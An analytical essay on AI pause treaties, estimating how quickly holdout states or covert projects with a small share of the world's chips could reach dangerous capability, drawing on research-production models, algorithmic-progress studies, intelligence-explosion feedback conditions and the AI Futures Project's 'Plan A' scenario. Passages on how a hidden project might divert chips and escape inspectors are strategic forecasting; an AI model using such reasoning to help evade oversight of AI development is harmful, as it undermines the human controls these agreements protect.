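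The relevant comparison for a holdout is with the leading developers, not the whole world. By King's count, American frontier laboratories used about 5 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. A holdout with 1% of the world's chips would have about 4% as many as those laboratories combined, and it could devote all of them to research, whereas the laboratories also had to serve customers.

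### Research effort that stops growing

Even the leaders would not have kept their historical pace with a fixed number of chips and staff. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, but so have staff and chips. The return to research (λ/β) is then about 1, meaning that each tripling of efficiency has required a tripling of effort. Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI give 0.95. Other estimates, based on the number of published papers, are higher. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central values from 1.2 to 1.9 for three fields of AI research.

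If the return and λ are both 1 and effort stops growing, efficiency rises by the same absolute amount each year instead of by the same factor. A group that starts at the historical pace would improve its methods 3.2-fold in two years, compared with ninefold under constant growth. After five years the improvement would be 6.5-fold instead of 240-fold, and after ten years 12-fold instead of 59,000-fold. The earlier table of pause lengths assumed threefold growth every year, so its long-run figures overstate what a holdout with constant resources could do by ordinary research.

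Whitfill and colleagues turned this reasoning into a forecast. They measured capability by the time horizon, a statistic from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. An AI model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do software tasks that the AI completes in half of its attempts. They assumed that the time horizon depends on effective compute, and that progress in methods depends only on the compute used for experiments. Time horizons and OpenAI's research compute had both grown at steady rates up to 2025. From this they derived that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of the time horizon.

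They checked one step of the derivation on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share the same methods but were trained with different amounts of compute. On logarithmic scales, time horizons rose with training compute in roughly a straight line, and a single slope explained 91% of the variation within families. The line flattened somewhat at the highest amounts of compute.

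Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, the rule implies that models would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. If the levelling-off is real, the delays are longer, and week-long tasks slip by seven years instead of two.

These dates assume that time horizons would otherwise have kept doubling every seven months, as they did from 2019 to 2025. The rule rests on a short record, and the test covered only two families of models. The result does not depend much on leaving out human researchers. When Whitfill and colleagues added them to the model, halving compute growth cut the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. Leaving out AI researchers matters more, and Whitfill and colleagues state that their model rules out a runaway acceleration driven by software alone.

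Within that limit, the rule can be used to estimate how much a chip cut-off would slow a holdout beyond the frozen frontier. In the earlier projection for China, a complete cut-off leaves its stock growing by about 15% a year. Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI's compute grew about 3.7-fold a year. Under the proportional rule, China's capabilities would eventually advance at about a ninth of OpenAI's pace. If China could still buy 5% of Nvidia's output, they would advance at a little over half of OpenAI's pace. Progress would slow to these rates gradually. With constant effort and the values above, it would still run at nearly half its starting speed after one year and a third after two.

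### Whether the largest discoveries need large runs

The exponent assumes that less compute means slower progress of the same sort. A holdout might instead miss the most important discoveries altogether, if they only show up in large experiments. A team at the University of Chicago's XLab looked into this, and one of its members describes the work in Josephson (2025), *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*

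The team reviewed design changes in the GPT, BERT, Llama and DeepSeek models since about 2017 and separated those that help at any scale from those that help only large models and have little effect on small ones or even make them worse. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, is in the second group. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mostly on small models, where memory was not a problem, so its value was not apparent until models grew.

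The team then added several of these changes to a scaled-down version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters and measured how much compute each one saved. Three changes that work at any scale together cut the compute needed 3.5-fold. In published results, scale-dependent advances such as the transformer gave gains of 10- to 50-fold or more. Josephson estimates that such advances account for perhaps 99% of all gains so far.

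Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reached a similar result with a different method. They tested the main innovations one at a time on small models and then combined them. Together the innovations reduced the compute needed 7.9-fold, and the total stayed below 100-fold even with estimates for the innovations they could not test. Ho and co-authors had estimated the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the missing gain to two changes that matter more at larger scale: the transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. When they extended their measurements to the compute budgets of 2023, these two changes made up 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

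They conclude that too little compute can keep researchers from recognising a good idea as well as from using it. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate from this work, that pre-training improves 1.5-fold a year for small runs and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier. At those rates, a hundredfold gain would take about eleven years with small runs and five at the frontier.

Neither study tested post-training methods, which matter most now. Josephson notes that post-training research often uses smaller models and many experiments, so it may need less compute. The XLab team used only one small model and relied on the literature for the rest of its classification. The 88% figure depends on the long extrapolation described above.

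Some scale-dependent advantages appear in small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues could see the transformer's growing advantage in runs of 3 × 10^16 FLOP, which a single H100 can complete in minutes. Josephson reports Davidson's objection that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress in methods has not slowed even though fewer frontier-sized runs are possible. Josephson replies that "small" experiments at a leading laboratory now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which he thinks is probably enough for skilled researchers to spot promising scale-dependent ideas.

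That reply defends the advantage of big laboratories over universities, but it should worry signers. Almost any state that might stay out could get a few hundred H100s, even with 99% coverage. If experiments of that size are enough, a chip shortage would slow a holdout by limiting how many ideas it could try, but it would not shut the holdout out of whole categories of discovery.

### A method that works on modest hardware

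Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility in an appendix that past progress favoured large runs because developers had the compute for them. Companies that expect more chips each year have little reason to look for methods suited to small runs, and companies without chips cannot easily check whether a method works in large ones. If developers faced a lasting limit on compute, they might look for methods that work better in small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

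A pause would put holdouts in that position, particularly those whose chip supply the signers had cut off. DeepSeek is the nearest example. According to Josephson, the final training run for DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a less capable version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.8 million chip-hours on H100s. But DeepSeek's most effective methods were among those that work best at scale, and it had more than a few hundred chips.

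Recent progress has also depended less on scale than the earlier record suggests. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, reports that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and gives better data as the probable explanation. A holdout can improve its data with skilled staff and existing models, though much of the best data comes from companies and contractors in signing states.

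Nobody knows how likely a breakthrough on modest hardware is. Historical trends are a poor guide because they describe developers who had little reason to look for one. Gundlach and colleagues find that progress has come in rare jumps, separated by long periods of small improvements. Even if a holdout's average progress is reassuringly slow, it may therefore still have some chance of a jump in any given year. Signers can allow for this with a larger margin, but they can't use the production model to calculate how large it should be.

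### The people who can do it

Chips are of little use for frontier research without people who know how to run it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 research staff, a few hundred of them critical, but nobody has published a proper count. Frontier laboratories doubled or tripled their total staff each year from 2023 to 2025, according to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite. At that pace, at least half of a company's employees at any time have been there for less than a year. The number of people who have worked on several generations of frontier models is therefore probably much smaller than the headcounts.

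The production model gives a rough estimate of how much migration speeds up research. If compute has an exponent of two-thirds and researchers one-third, multiplying the number of researchers by some factor has the same effect as multiplying the chips by the square root of that factor. If 100 frontier researchers move to a holdout that already has 1,000 of the same quality, its research goes about 3% faster. If the holdout has only ten, its research goes 2.2 times as fast, the same gain as from 3.3 times the chips. If the exponents are swapped, the move to the smaller holdout is equivalent to 121 times the chips.

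Migration is therefore most dangerous when the destination is a rich state that has bought many chips but has few experts. Signers who set a coverage share from chip counts alone would rate such a state as fairly safe, and that rating would be wrong within months if the state hired good experts.

The model probably understates the effect, because it treats all researchers as equal and counts only their labour, not the knowledge they bring. Josephson quotes Amodei as saying that frontier companies regularly find changes that save compute, often by about 1.2-fold, sometimes by 2-fold and occasionally by 10-fold. Companies keep many of these changes secret. A newcomer who remembered three unpublished twofold savings could in theory give a holdout an eightfold gain, nearly two years of progress at the historical rate. The real gain would be smaller because savings overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues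 combined the changes they had tested, they measured a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

Signers could respond with a "do-not-assist" rule, which would forbid their citizens and residents from working for, advising or sharing unpublished results with AI developers in holdout states. The United States set a precedent in October 2022, when it began requiring its citizens and residents to get a licence before helping certain Chinese plants produce advanced chips. A rule for AI researchers would be easier to apply to the few hundred people who matter most, since governments can identify them and find out whether they have taken a job abroad.

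A ban would work badly against private conversations, and against researchers who are citizens of the holdout state and want to go home. People whose careers had just been ended by the pause would also resent it. Signers would do better to combine the ban with pay. Keeping all 5,000 researchers employed on safety work at $1 million a year each would cost $5 billion a year, which is small compared with what their employers spend on chips.

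The effect of a do-not-assist rule depends on which countries sign it. If the United States and China both join, most experienced frontier researchers live under governments that could enforce it, and holdouts would have to train their own researchers. If China stays out, the rule might keep some American methods from reaching Chinese companies, but those companies already have skilled staff and experience training models near the frontier.

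### Chips that do research

AI systems that can do research would let a holdout make up for a shortage of people with chips. Whitfill and Wu write the total supply of research labour as

L = H + A × K_inf / c

H is the number of human researchers, K_inf is the compute the developer uses to run AI systems, and c is the compute needed to run one AI that does the work of one researcher. If c is one H100e, a holdout that sets aside 10,000 H100e gains the equivalent of 10,000 extra researchers, twice the research staff of the top AI companies. If it then doubles the efficiency of its methods, the same chips do the work of 20,000. Nobody knows the value of c, and no AI can yet replace a researcher completely, but the formula shows how a feedback loop arises in which better methods supply more research labour, which finds still better methods.

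Progress in AI can also make each AI researcher more useful. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better technology, which gets more research out of each chip and reduces the share of research tasks that only people can do. Because the tasks complement each other, those left to people limit how much the others contribute until AI can do them too.

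Whether the loop speeds up or dies out depends on whether the extra labour outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Cunningham and colleagues express this as a product of three numbers:

return to research × gain in research effort per gain in capability × gain in capability per gain in efficiency > 1

If the product of the three terms exceeds 1, progress accelerates without any growth in chips or human staff. The return to research is set at 1, and the last term is about 6.5, based on the relation between training compute and scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. The middle term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index has to make AI research more than 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research more than 15%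 more productive.

The available evidence suggests a smaller effect. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 along with Anthropic's coding agent, and Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff reported that its models made them up to four times as productive, and a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that feedback loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration.

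They call the calculation rough. They have almost no direct evidence for the middle term, which they believe is rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. Two of them wrote in METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* says newer systems are probably close to the threshold.

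The returns to extra AI labour also seem to diminish quickly. In a METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, while human researchers kept finding improvements for about $2,500 per 1% of speed-up.

### How far a shortage of chips would limit the loop

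A holdout's AI researchers would still need compute for their experiments. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if compute has an exponent of two-thirds and stays fixed, the return that determines whether the loop sustains itself falls to a third of its previous value. All their estimates of that return then drop below 1, so the acceleration dies out.

Davidson's formula gives a firmer limit. With today's research compute, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make progress in methods at most about 30 times as fast as it is now. The limit is proportional to compute, so a holdout with a hundredth of the leaders' research compute could reach at most about 0.3 times their present speed. Without AI researchers, the same formula gives the holdout 0.06 times the leaders' present speed.

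The limit depends on the formula, and it disappears under Whitfill and Wu's first result, in which labour replaces compute easily. Epoch AI considers the argument for a compute bottleneck suggestive but the evidence for it shaky, and sees plausible ways for automated researchers to get around the bottleneck. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns if AI automates AI research. Holdouts would also not run out of improvements soon. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that efficiency could rise by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after full automation, far more than any capability distance considered here.

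Economic growth could also accelerate AI progress. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates a world that fully automates software research and 5% of the research in other sectors. In the simulation, growth becomes explosive within six years, partly because higher output pays for more research. A large holdout with its own chip industry could benefit from this feedback. A small holdout that signers had cut off from chips would have the money but could not spend it on hardware.

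### What replaces a constant rate

The table shows how much a holdout would improve its methods beyond the frozen frontier during a five-year pause, starting from the leaders' historical pace of threefold a year. It uses Davidson's formula, a return to research of 1 and constant compute. The middle column assumes as many human researchers as the leaders had, and the last column assumes unlimited AI researchers from the first day. If methods kept improving threefold a year, every row would show about a 240-fold improvement.

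| Research compute relative to the leaders before the pause | Human researchers only | Unlimited AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 6.5-fold | about 170-fold |
| A tenth | 2.5-fold | about 17-fold |
| A hundredth | 1.3-fold | 2.6-fold |

For a holdout with a hundredth of the leaders' research compute, the constant rate overstates five years of progress by roughly a hundredfold, even with unlimited AI help. For one with a tenth, the overstatement is more than tenfold. These results are less certain at the top of the table. If the return to research is 1.9, the highest of the published central values, the last column becomes roughly 5,000-fold, 75-fold and 3.3-fold. The bottom row barely changes, because a slow holdout doesn't get far enough for the return to matter much.

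A constant rate can therefore be too high for a small holdout and too low for a large one that has automated its research. The actual rate also changes over time. When humans do all the research, progress is fastest at the start and slows as ideas get harder to find. When AI systems help, progress may be slow until they can do most of the work and then speed up sharply, as in Gan's scenario.

The bottom row holds only if labour cannot easily replace compute and nobody finds a method that needs much less compute. Signers can do little about either, but they can decide how capable the best models are when the pause begins. That matters because holdouts will soon have models of that level. If the condition set out by Cunningham and colleagues is still unmet at that point, a holdout has to reach self-sustaining research on its own. The AI Futures Project has used a model of this kind to estimate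 how long that would take a small hidden project.

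## A published estimate: how long a small hidden project would take

The estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that six authors released in July 2026 under the name Plan A, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. The estimate seems to be the fullest public attempt to work out how many years a project would take with a given share of the world's chips. It covers a covert project, in which a state signs an agreement and secretly breaks it, so its figures don't directly apply to a state that openly refuses to sign.

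### A slowdown in which both sides expect cheating

The researchers expect superintelligence in 2030 if nothing slows the race. In their scenario, the United States and China agree to regulate frontier AI together and delay superintelligence until 2040. The AI blog Planned Obsolescence describes this as basically an arms control deal that gives both countries time to make their systems safe without fearing that the other will race ahead. Most draft treaties call for a freeze, but in this scenario the two governments let AI improve under a ceiling that they raise together until the mid-2030s, when models are about as good as the best human experts. Those models then do safety research for several years. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

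Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) how the deal could work between governments that do not trust each other. The governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all existing ones, and move those into data centres that the other side can audit. Inspectors could trace most of the chips outside the largest sites through the customer records of Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC.

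The authors then suppose that China cheats competently. They estimate how many chips it could hide from inspectors, use a model of AI progress to estimate how quickly a secret project with those chips would advance, and allow for the chance that the United States discovers the project.

### How many chips the hidden project has

Accounts of the scenario give several figures for the hidden chips, which look contradictory at first. The last column of the table converts each figure using the authors' projection that the world will have 200 million H100e at the start of 2029.

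| Figure | What it refers to | Out of 200 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| About 500,000 H100e | The project in a side story within the scenario | 500,000 (0.25%) |
| 0.5% | Median estimate of what a competent effort could divert | 1 million |
| 0.1% to 1.4% | The 80% range for the same estimate | 200,000 to 2.8 million |
| 1.5% | Chips that inspectors fail to trace, according to Alexander | 3 million |

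Alexander's 1.5% is just above the top of the 80% range, and he describes it as the most that China could hide, so it is close to a worst case. The side story, by contrast, is about a project half the size of the median one. The authors have also given the median as 1.5 million H100e, before any allowance for detection. That is 0.5% of 300 million, so they presumably expect the world's stock to grow further before the deal starts.

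The 200 million figure is plausible. Adding Epoch AI's forecasts of Nvidia's output to a stock of about 50 million at the end of 2026 gives roughly the same total two years later.

The estimate of diverted chips assumes that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently and that China starts diverting chips one year before the deal. A conditional pause could easily give more than a year's notice, since everyone would know the trigger while signers were still trying to reach it. The 0.5% figure also assumes that the United States sees no unambiguous evidence of a violation, though it might see suspicious evidence.

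China may already have enough smuggled chips for a project of this size. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled there by the end of 2025, which is more than the whole stock in the side story, although those chips have many different owners. The smuggled chips made up about 3% of the world's stock at the time but would make up only 0.3% of a stock of 200 million. One author points out that a given number of hidden chips becomes harder to rule out as the world builds more. To rule out 500,000 hidden H100e, inspectors would have had to account for 97.5% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. They would have to account for 99% of a stock of 50 million and 99.75% of a stock of 200 million.

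### Fourteen years for one year's work

A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement worked out from the side story that the hidden project would match top human experts around 2043 and reach superintelligence around 2044. By the reader's count, the deal takes full effect in 2030, only a year before an unrestricted race would have ended in superintelligence. The reader did not understand why the hidden project would need more than ten years to do one year of work, especially if almost all new methods are public.

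The AI Futures Project replied that compute is a key driver of progress and that a covert project would have much less of it. In the scenario, about half of the world's 200 million H100e go to AI research and development, which is 200 times as many as the hidden project has.

We can check this answer with the research production model. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, a project with 1/200 of the compute works at about 1/14 of the speed. A year's work would then take about 14 years, from 2030 to 2044, which matches the date the reader found odd. The match is partly luck, because the other published exponents, 0.33 and 0.67, give about 6 years and about 35 years.

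The comparison with the whole industry also makes the plan look more effective than it should, because no single developer had all of those chips. The authors say elsewhere that a hidden project would have about a thirtieth of each leading laboratory's compute before the deal. Matching one such laboratory's work for the year would take the project between five and six years under the square-root rule, and about ten if the exponent is 0.67.

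Published methods and AI systems that can do research would help the hidden project. But as another reader objected, its chips would wear out. If 10% failed each year and the project could not replace them, only about a quarter of the original 500,000 would still work in 2043.

Alexander reports that a project with 1.5% of the world's compute would also need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself very rapidly. This is hard to reconcile with the side story's 14 years, because under the square-root rule, six times as many chips should cut that to less than six years. The model may give chips less weight than the authors' reply suggests, perhaps because hidden projects of any size benefit equally from published methods, or Alexander's summary may be imprecise. Either way, signers should not count on ten safe years with 1.5% of the world's compute missing.

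The same reader asked why the hidden project would not use the near-expert models on sale by the mid-2030s to finish its work. The authors think it would find this very hard to do undetected, because the two governments monitor what people use those models for. So a shortage of chips is only part of what slows the project in their scenario.

### Progress through chips instead of methods

Signers who allow AI to improve can rely on bigger training runs or better methods. Plan A favours bigger runs because methods spread far more easily than chips.

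Signers could get ten times as much effective compute by building ten times as many chips, which would not help a hidden project with 500,000 H100e. They could also get it by finding methods that are ten times as efficient, but if those methods leaked, the hidden project could do what would previously have taken 5 million H100e. The signers' relative lead would be unchanged, but the hidden project would be much closer to a dangerous capability.

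Extra chips would also let signers use safer but less efficient methods. For example, they could ban training that makes a model reason in a form people cannot read, and use more compute to make up for the lost performance. The paper calls this paying a safety tax.

Tom Davidson criticised the plan for piling up "dry tinder", a huge stock of chips that governments could switch to racing overnight if the deal collapsed. The proposed remedy is to build America's new data centres in Mongolia and China's in Canada. Each country could destroy its own chips before the other seized them but could not keep them in a conflict, so the extra compute would be lost if the deal collapsed. This depends on both governments accepting an arrangement that has no obvious precedent, and on both actually destroying the chips.

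Some readers would do the opposite and limit chips while allowing methods to improve slowly. One argued that governments are far better at controlling physical objects such as chips and chip factories than at judging whether a new training technique is too effective. He thought regulators could not slow the progress of methods by more than a factor of two. If he is right, the hidden project would progress faster than the published estimate assumes. Halving the historical rate of threefold a year, measured in orders of magnitude, would still leave about a 240-fold improvement over ten years. If two-thirds of that, again in orders of magnitude, leaked to the hidden project, its chips would become about 40 times as effective even if the project did no research.

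### How much would leak

One of the authors has estimated how much progress would reach a hidden project under three secrecy policies. Under total research transparency, which Plan A recommends, developers publish their training code and methods but protect model weights and some data. Under filtered transparency, a selected group of auditors and researchers is cut off from the outside world, sees the methods, and passes on safety findings that both governments have agreed to release. Under algorithmic security, the group is also cut off, and sends out almost nothing except an occasional yes-or-no signal.

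| Policy | Methods and data that leak | Weights that leak | Share of all progress that leaks | The same, if chips supply 80% of progress | Safety-relevant information that outsiders get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% | 21% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% | 10% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 3% | 0% |

The author assumes that half of all progress comes from methods and data and half from training compute. Anyone who steals a model's weights gains the benefit of the chips that trained it. Under total transparency, the leak is therefore half of 67% plus half of 10%, or about 38%. The author's table labels 67%, 47% and 14% as the fractions "defended", but the totals are correct only if these are the fractions that leak, so the label is probably a mistake.

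The fifth column applies the same formula to a world in which four-fifths of progress comes from chips. The leak falls by roughly half under every policy, which is the numerical argument for building capability through compute. A pause that froze training would have the reverse effect, because any progress signers made would come from methods and the fractions in the second column would apply to all of it. That progress would be much smaller, but probably not zero, because the AI Futures Project doubts that anyone can solve alignment without improving AI methods.

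The paper recommends publishing methods, even though this policy lets the most information reach hidden projects. Its argument is that regulators can only write good safety rules if many outside experts can examine the methods, and that companies have less reason to look for more powerful methods when competitors can copy them at once. To limit the risk from leaks, its plan relies on regulators keeping the progress of methods slow and on hidden projects being small or likely to be found. The estimated transfer is 67% rather than 100% because some published methods only help at large scale or depend on particular hardware.

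Readers found this the hardest part of the plan to accept. One called radical transparency "a big ask". Another warned that signers could never withdraw a published method, and a third that newly published techniques might make existing open-weight models dangerous. The last warning matters most for a pause with holdouts, because a holdout could apply such techniques to open-weight models without stealing or hiding anything. Signers worried about holdouts would probably do better with filtered transparency, which would leave outsiders with less than half of the safety information but cut the leak by more than a third.

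### A powerful method that needs few chips

All of these estimates assume that dangerous AI will continue to need a lot of compute. Some readers think researchers may discover a learning method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. One cited Steven Byrnes, a researcher who expects the decisive ideas to come from people experimenting with small models. Byrnes thinks that once such an idea was public, tens of thousands of groups around the world could build superintelligence. The reader who cited him wanted governments to restrict publication of AI research, as the United States has done with military radar.

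The authors disagree because sudden design improvements that work far below frontier scale have been rare, and because people have long tried to imitate the brain without success. They would worry more if someone could explain why Plan A would lead to more effort to find such a method than in the past. Another reader added that about 90% of progress in methods depends on scale, which is close to the figures that Josephson and Gundlach and colleagues report.

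This is a reasonable defence of Plan A, in which legal developers have plenty of chips and little reason to look for methods that don't need them. It is a weaker defence of a strict pause, because holdouts cut off from new chips would have a strong reason to look for such methods.

Another commenter asked what would keep the deal stable if publication were restricted and only Washington and Beijing knew of an extremely efficient method, since each could then use it without the other noticing. The reader who proposed the restrictions replied that they would mainly buy time. The authors also object that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

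One commenter suggested that signers should treat the compute needed for frontier AI as their main warning sign. If last year's best models could run and train on ordinary hardware, the agreement would formally remain in place but no longer control anything. For the same reason, Alexander thinks a deal between governments that do not trust each other can work for a few decades at most.

### The risk that remains

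In the modelling, a hidden project has about a 10% chance of matching top human experts undetected before 2040. One author, drawing on judgement as well as the model, puts the overall risk from covert projects at around 20%. That figure also covers cases in which a project comes close enough to overtaking the signers to force them to act. The same author sees about a 50% chance that the deal breaks down or seriously weakens within ten years. Outcomes after a breakdown would be only slightly better than after a successful covert project, so breakdown is the larger danger.

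The AI Futures Project team is very uncertain about this analysis and thinks it could easily be improved. Its members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing. Their confidence that a hidden project would be found also depends partly on technology that does not exist yet. They expect that by 2040, lie detectors and new ways of auditing AI systems without exposing private data will make governments very confident that no covert project exists. One author puts the chance of such lie detectors at about two in three if AI pauses at the level of top human experts. Without these tools, the team still thinks a project of this size would very likely be discovered, but is less sure.

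### What carries over to an open holdout

The relation between chips and speed should hold for any developer, secret or not, so it can also be applied to holdouts. A small state that starts with 500,000 H100e at the end of 2026 and loses its supply would have about 405,000 two years later, slightly fewer than the hidden project. If its researchers and models were equally good, it would need about 15 years to do the same work. China, in the projection with supply cut off, would have 3.6 million H100e, seven times the hidden project's stock. Under the square-root rule, it would need about five years, compared with the hidden project's 14. With continued exports and nearly 11 million H100e, it would need about three.

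The 10% and 20% risks do not apply to an open holdout, because they include the chance that someone discovers the hidden project and stops it. Signers would already know about an open holdout, but they might not act against it. They could cut off its chip supply, restrict its access to their models and monitor the growth of its data centres. The holdout could recruit openly, use all its chips on the task and run its own models on AI research unmonitored. Cutting off its chip supply would remove only some of these large advantages.

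Under Plan A, the signers also keep advancing their AI while a hidden project tries to catch up. If a pause froze the frontier instead, a holdout would overtake the signers as soon as it passed the frozen level. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A but might gain one in a full shutdown with chip factories dismantled. By 2040, the project in a shutdown could have improved its methods by one or two orders of magnitude and be a few years from automating AI research, with no legal AI industry ahead of it. The reader who had proposed dismantling the factories replied that espionage would probably expose such a project, and that governments which had destroyed their own chip industry would be willing to bomb it. The AI Futures Project thinks the comparison between Plan A and a shutdown could go either way.

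It also matters when the deal starts. One author places the start about a year before AI can fully automate coding, and thinks hidden projects would be much more worrying if governments waited until after that. An earlier start would help, both for this deal and for a pause with holdouts.

Plan A barely covers countries other than the United States and China. Alexander expects them to join as observers in return for a share of the benefits, but he doesn't consider their participation strictly necessary, because he thinks no other country can do much with AI. Yet these countries held about 18% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If they kept that share until 2029, they would have 36 million H100e, about 70 times as many as the hidden project. The estimate of more than ten years therefore applies only if they have joined or lost the use of their chips.

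## Working out the threshold: 80%, 95% and 99% compared

The AI Futures Project's estimate covers hidden projects under one agreement. To compare triggers, signers need a way to calculate how many years holdouts would take to reach the dangerous capability with any given share of computing power outside the pause. Nobody seems to have published one. The illustrative formula below combines separate estimates for chips, methods and research speed, and is no more reliable than they are.

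Holdouts reach the danger point when

log10(R / F) + g × s^b × t = D

R is the largest training run the holdouts can complete, and F is the run that produced the best model on the day the pause begins. The logarithm of R/F is the holdouts' immediate gain, in orders of magnitude, from training a bigger model with existing methods. The other term is their gain from research, where s is the outside share, g is frontier progress in orders of magnitude a year when all the world's research compute is in use, and t is the time in years. The exponent b converts a share of the compute into a share of the speed of progress. D is the capability distance.

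Forecasters have long added chips and methods together like this. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes how Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast converted expected progress in methods into an equivalent amount of training compute. Her target was the compute needed to train something like a human brain, and her median date for human-level AI was 2050. The target is the weak point of such forecasts, as D is in the formula.

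### The three triggers

The base case uses 20 million H100e, the documented stock at the end of 2025, and training runs of 100 days at 40% of full speed. The frontier run is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the estimate for Grok 4. The exponent is 0.5, the middle of the published range.

The capability distance of two orders of magnitude is a guess, and one of the few numbers to compare it with comes from fiction. A commenter on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* recalls that in *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by the same group, the leading company used 4 × 10^28 FLOP to produce an AI called Agent-5. That is 80 times the compute of Grok 4's training run, or 1.9 orders of magnitude more, before counting any improvement in methods. A signer who uses that story as a guide to superintelligence would choose a distance well above two orders of magnitude, while one who worries about AI that automates coding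 would choose a smaller distance.

I use two values for g. The first, 0.48, corresponds to the historical threefold improvement a year. The second, 1.3, corresponds to a twentyfold improvement, which is close to MIRI's estimate for catch-up progress. The second value is deliberately high, because frontier progress is probably slower than catch-up.

With 95% coverage, holdouts have 1 million H100e and can complete a run of about 3.46 × 10^27 FLOP. In the 3-fold case the time is

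t = (2 − log10(3.46 × 10^27 / 5 × 10^26)) / (0.48 × √0.05) = (2 − 0.84) / 0.107 ≈ 10.8 years.

| Coverage | Chips outside (H100e) | Gain from a larger run (orders of magnitude) | Research speed relative to the world | Years, 3-fold case | Years, 20-fold case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 million | 1.44 | 45% | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 95% | 1 million | 0.84 | 22% | 11 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 200,000 | 0.14 | 10% | 39 | 14 |

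A stricter trigger limits holdouts to smaller models and slows their research. Going from 80% to 95% adds about eight years in the 3-fold case and three in the 20-fold case. Going from 95% to 99% adds 28 and 10 years, respectively.

These gains depend entirely on the danger lying beyond the frozen frontier. If D is zero, as it is for the parity aim, the holdouts have enough chips under all three triggers and the formula gives zero time. In that case, raising the trigger from 80% to 95% delays them by days, based on the earlier chip counts. For a capability two orders of magnitude beyond the frontier, the same change delays them by years.

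The figure of 39 years is not a reliable basis for planning, because it assumes that AI research continues at a steady pace for four decades on the same chips. But if the other assumptions hold, 99% coverage would probably protect for longer than any pause with a fixed end date.

### A check against the AI Futures Project

For an outside share of 1.5%, the formula gives 29 years in the 3-fold case and 11 in the 20-fold case. Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's figure for the same share as "somewhere north of a decade". That fits 11 years, and although 29 is much longer, the phrase is too vague to rule it out.

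In Plan A's side story, a hidden project has 500,000 of the world's 200 million H100e (0.25%) and reaches superintelligence after about 14 years. With those chip numbers and the other inputs unchanged, the formula gives 61 years in the 3-fold case and 22 in the 20-fold case. A larger frontier run, which is likely by 2029, would lengthen both estimates further.

The scenario's project is faster because of three advantages that the formula leaves out. It starts when AI is about a year from automating coding, it benefits from methods that legal developers publish, and its own AI systems help with the research. A holdout that starts from a recent open-weight model would also have most of these advantages. For small outside shares, the 20-fold column is therefore safer to plan with. Twentyfold progress at the frontier is unlikely, but the higher rate partly makes up for the omitted advantages.

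### Changing one input at a time

The next table keeps coverage at 95% and changes a single input in each row.

| Change from the base case | Years, 3-fold case | Years, 20-fold case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 4.0 |
| Capability distance of 1 instead of 2 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Frontier run of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| AI makes research three times as fast | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| Exponent of 0.33 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
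| World stock of 50 million H100e | 7.1 | 2.6 |
| 8-bit arithmetic throughout training | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| Exponent of 0.67 | 18 | 6.6 |
| Frontier run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP | 20 | 7.4 |

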